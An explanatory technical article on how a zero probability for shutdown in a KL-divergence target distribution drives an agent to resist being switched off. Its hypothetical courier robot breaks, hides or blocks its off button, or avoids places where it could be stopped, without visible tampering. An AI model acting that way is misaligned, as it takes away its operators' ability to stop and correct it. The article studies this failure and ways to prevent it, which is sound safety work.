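# Shutdown and zero probabilities in KL target distributions

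## Goals written as target distributions

In control engineering and AI, an agent is a system that chooses its actions according to the outcomes it predicts for them. Designers usually give an agent its goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent picks the actions with the highest expected number. A designer can instead write the goal as a target distribution, which assigns each outcome a probability, meaning how often it should happen. The agent then picks the actions that bring its predicted probabilities as close as possible to the target. "Close" usually means that the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another, is small.

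A goal in this form can cause trouble in an agent that people need to be able to switch off. The KL divergence is infinite if the agent gives any probability to an outcome that has zero probability in the target, and a designer who lists the possible results of a job may easily leave out "someone switched it off halfway". No published study seems to deal directly with shutdown outcomes that have zero target probability, but the consequences follow from the definitions, and most take only a few lines of arithmetic to derive.

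### Outcomes, targets and divergence

A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation. For each available policy, the agent predicts how probable each outcome is, and these predictions form the outcome distribution, P. The target distribution, Q, gives the probabilities the designer wants the outcomes to have. Both distributions cover the same list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, so the probabilities in each add up to one. The agent can change P by changing its policy, but it cannot change Q.

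The KL divergence of P from Q is a sum over the outcomes x:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

*Discrete fully probabilistic design* (2021), a paper on deriving control policies from examples, gives the definition in this notation. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An outcome adds to the sum if the agent's predicted probability for it is higher than the target's, and subtracts from the sum if it is lower. The total is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are the same.

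Take a greenhouse controller with two possible outcomes at dawn, damp soil and dry soil. The designer's target is Q = (0.8, 0.2). Under some policy the controller predicts P = (0.6, 0.4). Then

D(P‖Q) = 0.6·ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4·ln(0.4/0.2) = −0.1726 + 0.2773 ≈ 0.105 nats.

The order of the two distributions matters. With P and Q swapped the same numbers give 0.092.

It matters far more when one of the probabilities is zero. The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes with probability above zero. TU Berlin's *Relative Entropy (Kullback-Leibler Divergence)*, a teaching text, gives the usual conventions that a term with P(x) = 0 counts as zero and a term with P(x) > 0 and Q(x) = 0 counts as plus infinity. So if the greenhouse target stays at (0.8, 0.2) and the controller makes damp soil certain, the divergence is only ln(1/0.8), or 0.223 nats, even though the designer wanted dry soil a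 fifth of the time. If instead the target is (1, 0), dry soil is outside its support, and the divergence is infinite even if the controller leaves only one chance in a million of dry soil.

Lecture notes from the Chinese University of Hong Kong give the same rule as a condition on supports. The divergence is finite only if the support of P lies inside the support of Q. Garrabé and Russo (2022), in *Probabilistic design of optimal sequential decision-making algorithms in learning and control*, build this condition into their definition by requiring P to be absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which for a finite list of outcomes means that P is zero wherever Q is.

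### The link to reward

Splitting the logarithm in the definition separates the part that depends on the target from the part that does not:

D(P‖Q) = −( Σ P(x)·ln Q(x) + H(P) ), where H(P) = −Σ P(x)·ln P(x)

The first sum is the expected value of ln Q under the agent's predictions. H(P) is the entropy of P, which measures how spread out the predictions are. It is zero when one outcome is certain and at most ln n for n outcomes. Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising the sum of expected ln Q and the entropy. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) derives the same split for an agent that acts over many time steps, and labels the two parts "expected preferences" and "curiosity".

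In this formula ln Q(x) sits where a reward would sit. The translation also runs the other way. Given a reward r(x), the designer can set Q(x) = exp(r(x))/Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Then ln Q(x) is r(x) minus a constant, and a constant does not affect which policy comes out best. (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, whose paper comes up next, print this formula with a minus sign in front of the reward. Their own description, in which the highest reward marks the most desired observation, requires a plus.)

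Doubling every reward does not change the behaviour of an agent that only maximises expected reward, but it does change the target distribution that the rewards translate into. The greenhouse's target, for example, goes from (0.8, 0.2) to roughly (0.94, 0.06).

A zero in the target corresponds to a reward of minus infinity, because ln Q(x) falls without limit as Q(x) approaches zero. Converting a reward function with finite values into a target distribution never produces a zero, however low the reward for an outcome, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. But a designer who writes the probabilities directly can introduce a zero by accidentally leaving out an outcome.

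### Matching a target and maximising it

The agent could also use the target by dropping the entropy term and maximising only expected ln Q, which is easy to confuse with minimising D(P‖Q). Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, call maximising expected ln Q the evidence objective and minimising D(P‖Q) the divergence objective. Suppose the greenhouse controller can set the probability of damp soil to any value. Three of its options compare as follows, with the target still at (0.8, 0.2).

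| Probability of damp soil | Expected ln Q | Entropy of P | D(P‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −0.778 | 0.673 | 0.105 |
| 0.8 | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |

The evidence objective selects the last row, where the controller makes damp soil certain because it is the most likely outcome in the target. The divergence objective selects the middle row, where the controller lets the soil dry out on one night in five, although it could have kept it damp.

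Whether this behaviour is perverse depends on what the designer meant by 0.2. If it was meant as a tolerance ("I can live with dry soil one night in five"), it is a mistake, because a divergence minimiser treats it as a quota. Millidge and colleagues see some merit in the behaviour. They connect it to probability matching, which psychologists observe in people who choose repeatedly between two options, one rewarded 90% of the time and the other 10%. Many people keep picking the worse option about a tenth of the time. They concede that this reduces reward in simple, stable settings, but suggest that the extra exploration may make up for the loss in settings that change or have hidden structure to learn, since the entropy term also favours actions from which the agent expects to gain information.

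A small simulation illustrates the difference between the evidence and divergence objectives. The target was a sum of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4, and the agent could adjust the means and variances of its own two bell curves. The agent's prediction collapsed into a sharp spike at the target's peak under the evidence objective, but matched the target almost exactly under the divergence objective. The two objectives become more similar as the target narrows, and they coincide when it is very sharply peaked.

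If the target Q gives an outcome zero probability, expected ln Q is minus infinity for any policy that gives that outcome some probability. Adding the entropy back doesn't change this, because the entropy of a distribution over three outcomes is at most ln 3, about 1.1 nats.

### Where the approach comes from

Several fields arrived at this kind of goal more or less separately. The closest to the form used above is fully probabilistic design, a branch of control theory. An engineer describes the loop of controller and environment with one probability distribution, writes a second, "ideal" distribution for how the loop should behave, and computes the randomised policy that minimises the KL divergence from the first to the second. In one demonstration, Garrabé and Russo took the ideal distribution from recordings of a pendulum with a half-kilogram mass and used it, without writing a reward,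 to control a pendulum with a one-kilogram mass. In 50 simulations, the resulting policy swung the heavier pendulum upright along much the same path as in the recordings.

Kárný and Molnárová (2024), in *Discounted fully probabilistic design of decision rules*, claim that the method strictly extends the standard theory of reward-based decisions, because a suitable ideal distribution can approximate any reward problem, while many ideal distributions have no equivalent in rewards. Their ideal distribution is high on desired behaviour, small on undesired behaviour and zero on forbidden behaviour, so some zeros in this literature are deliberate. *Towards Tsallis Fully Probabilistic Design* (2026) keeps the ideal distribution but examines a different divergence.

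KL control, which Garrabé and Russo trace to work by Emanuel Todorov and Bert Kappen, began from a different reading of Q. In Todorov's version Q describes the passive dynamics, that is, what the system would do if nobody controlled it, and the divergence is the price of pushing the system away from that. A separate cost carries the goal. The objective in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (2009) has this shape, a divergence KL(p‖q) plus an expected cost R. The two parts fold into a single target, because

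KL(p‖q) + expected R = KL(p‖q*) − ln Z, with q*(x) = q(x)·exp(−R(x))/Z.

A zero in q stays zero after the folding, whatever R is. This is useful in Todorov's setting because, as Garrabé and Russo point out, it keeps the controller from planning physically impossible moves. A zero there means "cannot happen" rather than "should not happen", though the mathematics is the same for both.

Active inference comes from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and others use it to explain perception and action in brains. In this theory, an organism has a model of the world biased toward the observations it prefers, and acts to minimise expected free energy. This quantity can be split into a "risk" term, which is the KL divergence from predicted states to preferred ones, and a penalty for ambiguous observations. Expected free energy is related to the divergence objective but not identical to it, and Millidge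 and colleagues show that it bounds the divergence only under certain conditions.

Hafner and colleagues, including Friston, tried to combine these lines of work. Their agent minimises a single divergence between the actual and target joint distributions of its sensory inputs and internal variables. The same target serves as the model the agent uses to interpret past inputs and as the preferences that guide its future actions. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments. It also defines the target "over the same support" as the actual distribution, which excludes outcomes that can happen but have zero probability under the target.

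Soft actor-critic and similar popular reinforcement-learning algorithms resemble target matching, but the entropy term they add to the reward is the entropy of the agent's actions, whereas the divergence D(P‖Q) contains the entropy of outcomes. Millidge and colleagues therefore classify these algorithms under the evidence objective. Control engineers also use KL divergence as a computational tool. In the tutorial *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (2025), the engineer starts with an ordinary cost, turns it into a distribution over optimal trajectories, and then fits a controllable distribution to it.

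### The safety case for matching

Beren Millidge, the first author of the 2021 paper, argued in 2022 that matching a distribution is safer than maximising a reward. He made the familiar point that maximisers push toward whatever scores highest, and if the reward function is noisy, learned from data or slightly wrong, the highest score is likely to be at a point where the error is large. An agent that matches a distribution has no reason to seek out that point. If many outcomes are about equally acceptable, the target is broad, and the agent does best by giving each of them about the same chance.

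Millidge also argued from high-dimensional probability that the single most probable point of a distribution can be quite unlike the samples drawn from it. If the greenhouse has a 0.8 chance of damp soil on each of a hundred independent nights, the most probable sequence is a hundred damp nights, but nearly every sampled sequence has around eighty. A maximiser aims for the most probable outcome, while a matcher aims for typical ones, which Millidge expected to be much more robust. He added that many imagined AI catastrophes, such as a universe converted into paperclips, are states of very low entropy, so the entropy term counts against them.

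The first part of this argument seems right for targets that really are broad, but it rests on mathematical intuition rather than an experiment, and it weakens as the target narrows. The point about entropy is less convincing. A future full of paperclips has low entropy, but so does one in which a machine reliably does its job, and the entropy term penalizes both. The larger limitation here is that a broad target over the outcomes on the designer's list doesn't help with an outcome missing from the list.

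### The shutdown problem as two demands

Suppose an agent's operators have a button meant to stop it. They need the agent to shut down when they press the button, and they need the agent neither to stop them from pressing nor to get them to press.

An agent can meet either demand while failing the other. If it always obeys the button but has cut the wire, it never disobeys a press, because none reaches it, yet it fails the second demand. An agent that leaves the button alone but keeps working after a press fails the first. The second demand also covers an error that people tend to forget. A badly written goal could make shutdown attractive, and an agent with such a goal might alarm its operators on purpose to get them to press the button.

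The press probability is the probability that the operators press the button under a given policy. It can differ between policies without any interference by the agent. For example, a robot that drives carefully gives people fewer reasons to stop it. The problem arises when the agent chooses a policy because of its effect on the press probability.

### A courier robot

Most of the argument from here on uses one example, in which both the robot and the numbers are invented. The robot has to take a parcel across a site while operators watch, and they can press a button to shut it down. The errand can end in three ways: the robot delivers the parcel, the errand ends with neither a delivery nor a button press, or the operators press the button and the robot stops. The designer, thinking about deliveries, gave these outcomes target probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, respectively.

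The robot can choose between two policies. Under Leave, it does its delivery work and does not touch the button. Under Disable, it first breaks the button so that nobody can press it, which leaves less time and effort for deliveries.

| | Delivered | Undelivered | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, Q | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| P under Leave | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| P under Disable | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

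This robot always stops when a working button is pressed, so it meets the first demand by construction. The last column therefore also gives the probability of a press, which is one in twenty errands under Leave and zero under Disable. Only the second demand, that the robot not interfere with the pressing, depends on which policy the robot picks.

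## How shutdown gets zero probability, and what the agent then does

The courier's designer gave shutdown zero probability because they thought only about deliveries. Zeros also get into targets in less obvious ways, and their effect depends on whether the agent's own predictions give the missing outcome any probability.

### Where the zeros come from

Some designers assign zero probability on purpose, as Kárný and Molnárová do for forbidden behaviour in fully probabilistic design. A designer may rule out shutdown this way by accident. For example, a site manager worried about fire safety might forbid a robot to stand still in a corridor, which also gives zero probability to the robot being switched off there, since it would then stand still.

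The target in this method assigns a probability to each complete history of the system. For every time step, it multiplies the desired probability of the next state, given the current state and the action, by the desired probability of the action, given the current state. The product of these factors over all time steps is the history's probability, so a single zero factor makes it zero. If the step from "running" to "off" has zero desired probability, the target therefore gives zero probability to every history in which the robot shuts down, even if it had already delivered the parcel.

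A zero among the desired actions causes a different problem. In Kárný and Molnárová's solution, the optimal probability of an action is proportional to its desired probability times a factor for its expected consequences, so the agent never takes an action whose desired probability is zero. If a robot has to carry out its own shutdown and "power down" has zero desired probability, the robot keeps working after someone presses the button. The courier avoids this failure only because it always stops when someone presses a working button.

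When engineers estimate a target from recorded examples, any event missing from the examples gets zero probability unless they correct for it. *Discrete fully probabilistic design* counts how often each state follows each action in the recordings and adds small constants to the counts, because an event absent from the data would otherwise lead to a division by zero or the logarithm of zero. Without such constants, shutdown gets zero probability if nobody pressed the button during the recordings. If operators press it on 1% of errands, the chance that a hundred recorded errands contain no press is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the engineer keeps only successful errands as examples, shutdown is certain to get a zero, because an errand that ends in shutdown is left out.

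*A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) points out that one such empty category is enough to make the divergence infinite. *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) excludes the case by definition, as Garrabé and Russo do. This keeps the theory simple but gives engineers no guidance on what to do when a category is empty.

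A target can also get zeros from a reference model. In KL control, the reference is the system's passive, uncontrolled dynamics. In *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, Todorov (2009) requires the controller to give zero probability to every state change that has zero probability under those dynamics, because the divergence would otherwise not be well defined. In the lecture slides *Linearly-Solvable Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, Todorov (2014) uses the term "feasible control set" for the controls that satisfy this condition.

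The condition is harmless if the controller can choose every transition probability, as Todorov's discrete version assumes. A courier robot can't do this, because whether its button is pressed depends partly on the people around it. If an engineer estimates the passive dynamics from a robot driving around an empty test hall, they will contain no presses. The method then requires presses to have zero probability, even though the robot can't prevent them by steering. Todorov acknowledges a limitation of this sort in his 2009 paper, which says that the framework cannot model disturbances of a kind that the controls could not produce.

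Some reinforcement learning has the same restriction, because it limits how far a policy may move from a reference policy. *ReFORM* (2026) contains a proof that any finite limit on the KL divergence keeps the policy's support inside the reference's. If the reference policy never powers down on request, training under such a limit cannot teach the robot to do so. (Many neural-network policies give every action at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros of this kind are less common there.)

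A forgotten outcome does not always get zero probability. Suppose the courier's designer had listed only two outcomes, "delivered" and "not delivered", at 0.9 and 0.1. A shutdown then counts as a non-delivery, so Leave has P = (0.85, 0.15) and a divergence of 0.012 nats, against 0.51 for Disable, and the robot leaves the button alone. The designer forgot shutdown in both versions, but only the longer list made it a separate outcome with probability zero. To find the zeros, a checker has to consider each way people might stop the robot, work out which listed outcome it falls under, and check that outcome's probability.

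### An agent that cannot predict shutdown

Suppose the courier's model has no shutdown outcome and divides all its probability between "delivered" and "undelivered". The target's zero for shutdown then has no effect, and the robot has no reason to touch the button.

This lasts only as long as the robot's model stays the same. The robot might see someone switch off another robot and add shutdown to its list of possible outcomes. If its software assigns zero probability to every outcome the target doesn't list, the divergence for Leave changes from finite to infinite, even though nobody has edited the target. A robot that ignored the button throughout testing could therefore start to disable it after a routine model update.

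It can also be hard to tell whether a model leaves shutdown out. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) studied AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model of its environment and maximises expected total reward. The probabilities that AIXI gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than one. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it dies, meaning that it receives no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that such an agent behaves exactly as if its model contained a zero-reward death state, even though nobody wrote one.

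The effect of this hidden zero depends on the other rewards. Martin and colleagues show that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if the rewards are positive, because zero is then the worst it can get. If they are all negative, zero is the best it can get, and the agent seeks death.

A KL agent with a similar gap in its predictions would tend to seek shutdown. Say the courier's probabilities for "delivered" and "undelivered" add up to 0.95 under Leave, and its software sums over only those two outcomes. The score is

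0.85·ln(0.85/0.9) + 0.10·ln(0.10/0.1) ≈ −0.049 nats.

A true divergence is never negative, so this number indicates a bug. The robot can lower the score further by making both listed outcomes rarer. The score reaches its minimum of −1/e, or about −0.37 nats, when the robot cuts both outcomes to 1/e of their target rates and gets people to switch it off on the other 63% of errands.

The way a program estimates the divergence can cause the same bug. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) explains that an estimator that samples from Q never draws an outcome that has zero probability under Q, so it misses the infinite term. For Leave, the simplest estimator of this type averages −0.049 nats.

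Learning may also push an agent's estimate of shutdown toward zero. Each time AIXI survives a risk, it becomes more confident that its environment is safe. Martin and colleagues show that AIXI's estimated probability of death, along the path it follows, tends to zero even if the real probability does not, because an agent never observes its own death. This result depends on death being final, so it would not apply to a robot that people restart after each shutdown and that can read its own logs. If the target gives shutdown a probability of exactly zero, the divergence is still infinite for any estimate above zero, however small.

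### Leave against Disable

The courier in the running example does predict shutdown, at 0.05 under Leave. Its two policies score as follows:

Leave: 0.85·ln(0.85/0.9) + 0.10·ln(0.10/0.1) + 0.05·ln(0.05/0) = ∞

Disable: 0.5·ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.1) + 0 = −0.294 + 0.805 ≈ 0.51 nats

The robot therefore breaks the button, although deliveries fall from 85% of errands to 50%.

A larger fall in deliveries would not change this. A robot that is never off scores worst when it fails every errand, P = (0, 1, 0), which gives a score of ln(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats. Raising the target for deliveries to 0.99 and lowering the target for failures to 0.01 increases that score to 4.6 nats, which is still finite. So the robot prefers failing every errand to accepting a one-in-twenty, or even a one-in-a-billion, chance of shutdown. The score for Leave would be infinite whatever people's reasons for pressing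 the button, even if they only ever pressed it to stop the robot from running someone over.

When the agent plans over many time steps, it also avoids earlier actions that could leave it unable to rule out shutdown. Kárný and Molnárová solve their problem by working backward from the last step, computing for each state s a number n(s) between 0 and 1. The lowest divergence the agent can reach from that state is −ln n(s). If every action available in a state leaves some chance of a forbidden outcome, n(s) is 0 and the divergence is infinite. Any earlier action that might lead into that state then gets zero probability, as long as the agent has a safer alternative.

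For example, if people in a yard are always close enough to press the button, the courier robot may be unable to rule out a press once it is inside. It will then not enter the yard, even if the parcel has to go there. An operator might see only the robot repeatedly choosing odd routes or refusing certain jobs, with no sign of tampering.

### Ties at infinity

The robot breaks the button because Disable reduces the probability of shutdown to exactly zero. Suppose it also has a third policy, Hide, in which it stacks pallets in front of the button so that people reach it on only 0.001% of errands. Hide scores infinity, as Leave does, so the objective does not favor Hide over Leave. An exact zero in the target therefore creates an unlimited incentive to make shutdown impossible, but none to make it unlikely.

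If no policy makes the probability of shutdown exactly zero, every policy scores infinity and the objective cannot rank them. This could happen if a broken button still works once in a million presses. If the designer also forgot that thieves might take the parcel, and this happens on 0.1% of errands whatever the robot does, then Disable scores infinity too. The careless target then gives no guidance about deliveries either, and a robot that never leaves its charging station scores the same as one that does its job well.

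The theory of fully probabilistic design excludes this case by assumption. Kárný and Molnárová's result on step-by-step planning requires at least one set of decision rules with a finite expected loss. If there is none, n(s) is zero at the starting state, and the formula for the optimal action divides zero by zero.

The same difficulty arises in Pascal's Wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* discusses Jeffrey, Duff and Hájek's objection that if an outcome has infinite value, any strategy that gives it a positive probability has infinite expected value. Tossing a coin to decide whether to believe is then as good as believing. In the courier's case, the value of shutdown is infinitely negative, so any chance of shutdown is as bad as certain shutdown.

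The tie also occurs when training language models, which typically give every possible text at least a tiny probability. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a target that gives zero probability to every output with zero reward. The divergence from the model to that target is infinite however the engineer tunes the training, and the paper concludes that this divergence is "simply not a viable objective".

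Careful reasoning about uncertainty also leads to the tie. Cromwell's rule, named by the statistician Dennis Lindley, advises against giving anything a probability of 0 or 1 unless logic alone settles it, because under Bayes' theorem no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. Lindley suggested leaving perhaps one chance in a million that the moon is made of green cheese, since someone who gave it zero would stay unconvinced even if astronauts brought back samples of the cheese. An agent that follows this rule gives shutdown some probability under every policy, even after it has cut the wire, because there might be a second wire. If the target gives shutdown a probability of exactly zero, all of the agent's policies tie.

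It would be a mistake to rely on a well-calibrated agent's apparent lack of incentive to disable its button. The program still has to pick a policy, and its choice may depend on details that nobody thought of as part of the goal. For example, it might take whichever policy comes first in the list. It might also compute the shutdown term for Disable as 0·ln(0/0), which standard computer arithmetic evaluates as "not a number" unless the programmer has specified that the term counts as zero.

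An agent that scores policies by simulation is more worrying. Say it simulates each policy a thousand times and uses the observed frequencies as P. The simulations of Leave will almost certainly include a shutdown, so Leave scores infinity. There is a 99% chance (0.99999^1000) that no simulation of Hide includes a shutdown, in which case Hide gets a finite score. With exact probabilities, the two policies tie, but this robot will nearly always stack the pallets.

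### The limit of ever smaller floors

There is also a more principled way to break the tie. Put a small positive floor, ε, in the target where the zero stands, scale the other target probabilities down slightly to make room, and see how the policies rank as ε shrinks toward zero. If s is the probability of shutdown under a policy, its score is

D(P‖Q) = s·ln(1/ε) + R,

where R collects all the other terms and stays bounded as ε shrinks. The factor ln(1/ε) grows without limit, so for any two policies with different values of s, the one with the smaller s eventually has the lower score. R decides only between policies with the same s. In the limit, the agent ranks policies first by how unlikely they make shutdown, and uses everything else, including deliveries, to settle what remains.

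This brings back the absolute incentive in a broader form. Hide now beats Leave, and Disable beats Hide. Disable still beats both if it fails once in a million errands, so Cromwell's rule no longer offers protection. The unavoidable thefts do not help either, because with the same floor for both omitted outcomes, the agent compares their total probability, which is 5.1% for Leave and 0.1% for Disable.

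The limit can be a poor guide to what happens at any floor a designer might actually use. A policy that cuts shutdown only from 5% to 4.9% and never delivers a parcel beats Leave in the limit, but only once ε is below about 10^−952, far smaller than any positive number a computer's standard number format can store. Large differences in shutdown probability decide the ranking at much larger values of ε.

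No published work seems to derive this ranking for shutdown, but planning research has a close analogue. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) studies agents that try to reach a goal at the lowest expected cost and may fall into a dead end, a state from which they cannot reach the goal. One of its examples is climbing Mount Everest, where no plan removes the risk of death. If a dead end has infinite cost and no policy is sure to avoid it, every policy has infinite expected cost, so the planner cannot use expected cost to choose between them.

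Kolobov and colleagues replace the single score with two criteria. The agent first maximises its probability of reaching the goal, then, among the policies that achieve this maximum, chooses the one with the lowest expected cost on the routes that reach the goal. They also prove that a large enough finite penalty gives the same optimal policies. With a smaller penalty, the agent may accept a higher risk of failure to lower its expected cost. In their example, one action costs 3 and always succeeds, while another costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. With a penalty of 4 for the dead end, both have an expected cost of 3.

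They tested the finite version on problems from two standard planning domains, using a penalty of 500. On every problem it found a policy that was also optimal under the infinite penalty, and it ran at least ten times faster. The KL case is similar for a finite list of policies, because the order of the policies stops changing below some floor.

This order of priorities makes sense for a climber, because dying is worse than any delay. A designer who leaves shutdown out of the target distribution gives the agent the same priorities without having decided that shutdown is a catastrophe.

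### Expected free energy and instrumental convergence

One argument in AI alignment concludes more broadly that active inference agents, which minimise expected free energy, would resist shutdown whatever their designers wanted. According to the argument, such an agent keeps itself in conditions that it prefers and can predict, and guards against surprises over a possibly endless future. Minimising expected free energy would then amount to instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on, because those means help with almost any goal.

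This view has some merit. Expected free energy contains a KL divergence, so if the preferences assign shutdown zero probability, the same calculation applies as for the courier. Living things also have preferences that evolution shaped for survival, and for them the two ideas may well be nearly the same.

The courier breaks its button because the target itself rules out shutdown, not as a means to something else. It chooses Disable even though that makes deliveries much less likely. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) separates the usual worry, that an agent protects itself in order to achieve other things, from the case where it treats self-preservation as an end. In the paper's example, people want the agent to shut down, but the agent collects a proxy reward for steps toward shutdown, so it may have a reason to stay on and keep collecting. A zero in the target also makes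 avoiding shutdown an end in itself, though without any proxy reward. If the designer instead makes shutdown the preferred outcome, the agent will try to bring it about by minimising the same kind of quantity.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) concludes that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial additional assumptions before it supports a prediction of catastrophic resistance to shutdown. Its reason is that self-preservation may help with some goal without helping with the full set of an agent's final goals.

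In the two-outcome version of the courier's target, shutdown matters only because it prevents deliveries, so any incentive to avoid it is instrumental. Leave scores 0.012 nats. If the robot could disable the button without affecting its work, and the errands people used to interrupt then went as well as the others, the score would fall to about 0.0002. The robot would therefore have an incentive of roughly 0.012 nats to disable the button, which a small loss of deliveries would outweigh. When the target lists shutdown separately at zero, no loss of deliveries is large enough to outweigh the incentive. Expected free energy, or any other objective built on a divergence, can produce either incentive, depending on the probabilities in the target.

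## Replacing the zero with a small probability or another divergence

A designer who wants the courier robot to treat shutdown as bad, but not infinitely bad, can replace the zero in the target with a small positive probability, or keep the zero and score policies with a different measure of the distance between P and Q. Either change can stop the robot from choosing Disable. But both still penalize shutdown, so the robot will interfere with the button if the penalty for interfering is small enough.

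### A small floor

With a floor of ε for shutdown, the courier's target becomes (0.9·(1−ε), 0.1·(1−ε), ε), and each unit of probability on shutdown adds roughly ln(1/ε) nats to an action's score. The rest of Leave's score, 0.85·ln(0.85/0.9) + 0.05·ln 0.05, is −0.198, so Leave scores about 0.05·ln(1/ε) − 0.198 nats. Disable stays at 0.51 because its probability of shutdown is zero.

| Floor, ε | ln(1/ε) | Leave | Disable | The robot picks |
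|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 6.9 | 0.15 | 0.51 | Leave |
| 10^−6 | 13.8 | 0.49 | 0.51 | Leave |
| 10^−9 | 20.7 | 0.84 | 0.51 | Disable |
| 10^−12 | 27.6 | 1.18 | 0.51 | Disable |

The scores are equal when ln(1/ε) is about 14.2, so the robot breaks the button only if ε is below about 7×10^−7.

A floor also removes the ties at infinity. With a floor of ε, no policy can score worse than ln(1/ε), which is 6.9 nats for ε = 10^−3, so the robot can compare its policies even if it assigns some probability to shutdown under all of them. But every forgotten outcome, including theft of the parcel, needs a floor too, or the ties come back.

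### Floors that nobody chose

Programmers often avoid taking the logarithm of zero by first raising very small numbers to some minimum. In a program that computes D(P‖Q), this replaces the target's zeros with that minimum. For example, a function in the R utility file *R/a-utils.R* replaces anything below 10^−15 with 10^−15 before taking the logarithm. The constant is internal, so the package's users may never see it. A similar function in another package's *R/utils.R* has a default minimum of 10^−300. Leave would score 1.5 nats if the courier's software used the first function and 34 if it used the second, and the robot would break the button in both cases.

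Some programs might use machine epsilon, the gap between 1 and the next larger number the number format can store, as the minimum probability. The University of Helsinki's *Chapter 1 Numerical mathematics* gives about 1.19×10^−7 for single precision. With this floor, Leave scores 0.60 nats, so the robot breaks the button. In half precision the gap is 2^−10, or about 0.001, and Leave scores 0.15 nats, so the robot leaves the button alone. Switching the software from half to single precision to make it more accurate would therefore cause the robot to break its button.

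Some "safe" logarithms don't set a floor on the probability. The one in Pyro, a probabilistic programming library, limits the gradient (the slope that learning algorithms follow) but still returns minus infinity for zero. One can test a program for a floor by computing the KL divergence from the target of a hypothetical policy that makes shutdown certain. If the result is infinite, there is no floor, and if it is a finite number c, the floor is e^−c.

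Gaussian targets have no exact zeros, but their tails have a similar effect. *Sensitivity and safety of fully probabilistic control* (Guillen Pegueroles and Russo, 2019) analyses controllers whose ideal distributions are all Gaussian. Suppose a designer used such a target for a robot's speed, with a mean of 1 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.1. Standing still is then ten standard deviations from the mean and carries a penalty of 10²/2 = 50 nats, about the same as if a zero had been replaced with a probability of 2×10^−22. The designer may have chosen 0.1 to keep the ride smooth, without considering its effect when someone switches the robot off.

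### Choosing a floor deliberately

To choose a floor, the designer needs the score that the robot can reach with the button out of action, D_off, and an estimate of how often people would press a working button, s. If R is the part of Leave's score that does not depend on the floor, the robot leaves the button alone when

ε > exp( −(D_off − R)/s )

For the courier, this is exp(−(0.511 + 0.198)/0.05), or 7×10^−7. The result is very sensitive to s because s is in the denominator of the exponent. The next table keeps the ratio of delivered to undelivered errands fixed and changes only how often people press.

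| Press probability under Leave | Smallest floor at which the robot leaves the button alone |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7×10^−7 |
| 10% | 2×10^−4 |
| 20% | 6×10^−3 |

A floor of 10^−6 works if operators press the button on 5% of errands but fails if they press it on 10%. So a robot that has accepted shutdown for months might start breaking its button when it begins to malfunction and people stop it more often, which is when they most need the button. The designer should choose the floor using the highest press probability that the robot might ever predict.

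The estimate of D_off matters just as much. Disable is an unusually clumsy way to interfere, since the robot loses more than a third of its deliveries by doing it. With a floor of 10^−3, the robot would break the button if it could still deliver on about 71% of errands afterwards.

The robot might also have a policy, Block, under which it works normally and steps in front of the button only when someone comes to press it. Suppose the errands that people try to stop then end without a delivery. Under Block, the robot's predictions are (0.85, 0.15, 0), which score about 0.012 nats plus a negligible amount for the floor. Leave beats this only if the floor is above about 1.5%. A floor that large is hardly a stand-in for zero, and the designer who sets it is asking for a noticeable rate of shutdowns.

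If the floor ε is below the press probability, the robot still has some incentive to prevent shutdowns, because its score improves if it brings the probability of shutdown closer to ε without changing how the other errands turn out. But the floor makes this incentive finite, so a loss of deliveries can outweigh it.

The designer also gives up absolute bans. If software puts a floor of 10^−15 under the whole target, then even an outcome that should be forbidden, such as running someone over, has a finite penalty. A one-in-a-million chance of it carries a penalty of 10^−6·ln(10^9), or about 0.00002 nats, which a tiny improvement in deliveries could offset. It is safer to set floors for individual outcomes and leave the deliberate zeros alone, as long as the robot has some policy that avoids them with certainty.

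### Other measures of distance

The KL divergence belongs to a family called f-divergences. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *f-Divergence Inequalities*, give a general formula that also covers outcomes with zero target probability. For a finite list of outcomes it is

D_f(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x)·f( P(x)/Q(x) ) + f′(∞)·P(Q = 0)

The sum covers the outcomes with target probability above zero. The function f is convex, meaning its graph never bends downward, and f(1) is zero. P(Q = 0) is the total probability that the agent gives to outcomes outside the target's support. The penalty per unit of that probability, f′(∞), is the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. There is also a penalty for making a target outcome impossible, because an outcome with P(x) = 0 adds Q(x)·f(0) to the sum.

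| Divergence | f(t) | f′(∞) | f(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D(P‖Q) | t·ln t | infinite | 0 |
| Total variation | ½·\|t − 1\| | ½ | ½ |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½·[t·ln t − (1+t)·ln((1+t)/2)] | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D(Q‖P) | −ln t | 0 | infinite |

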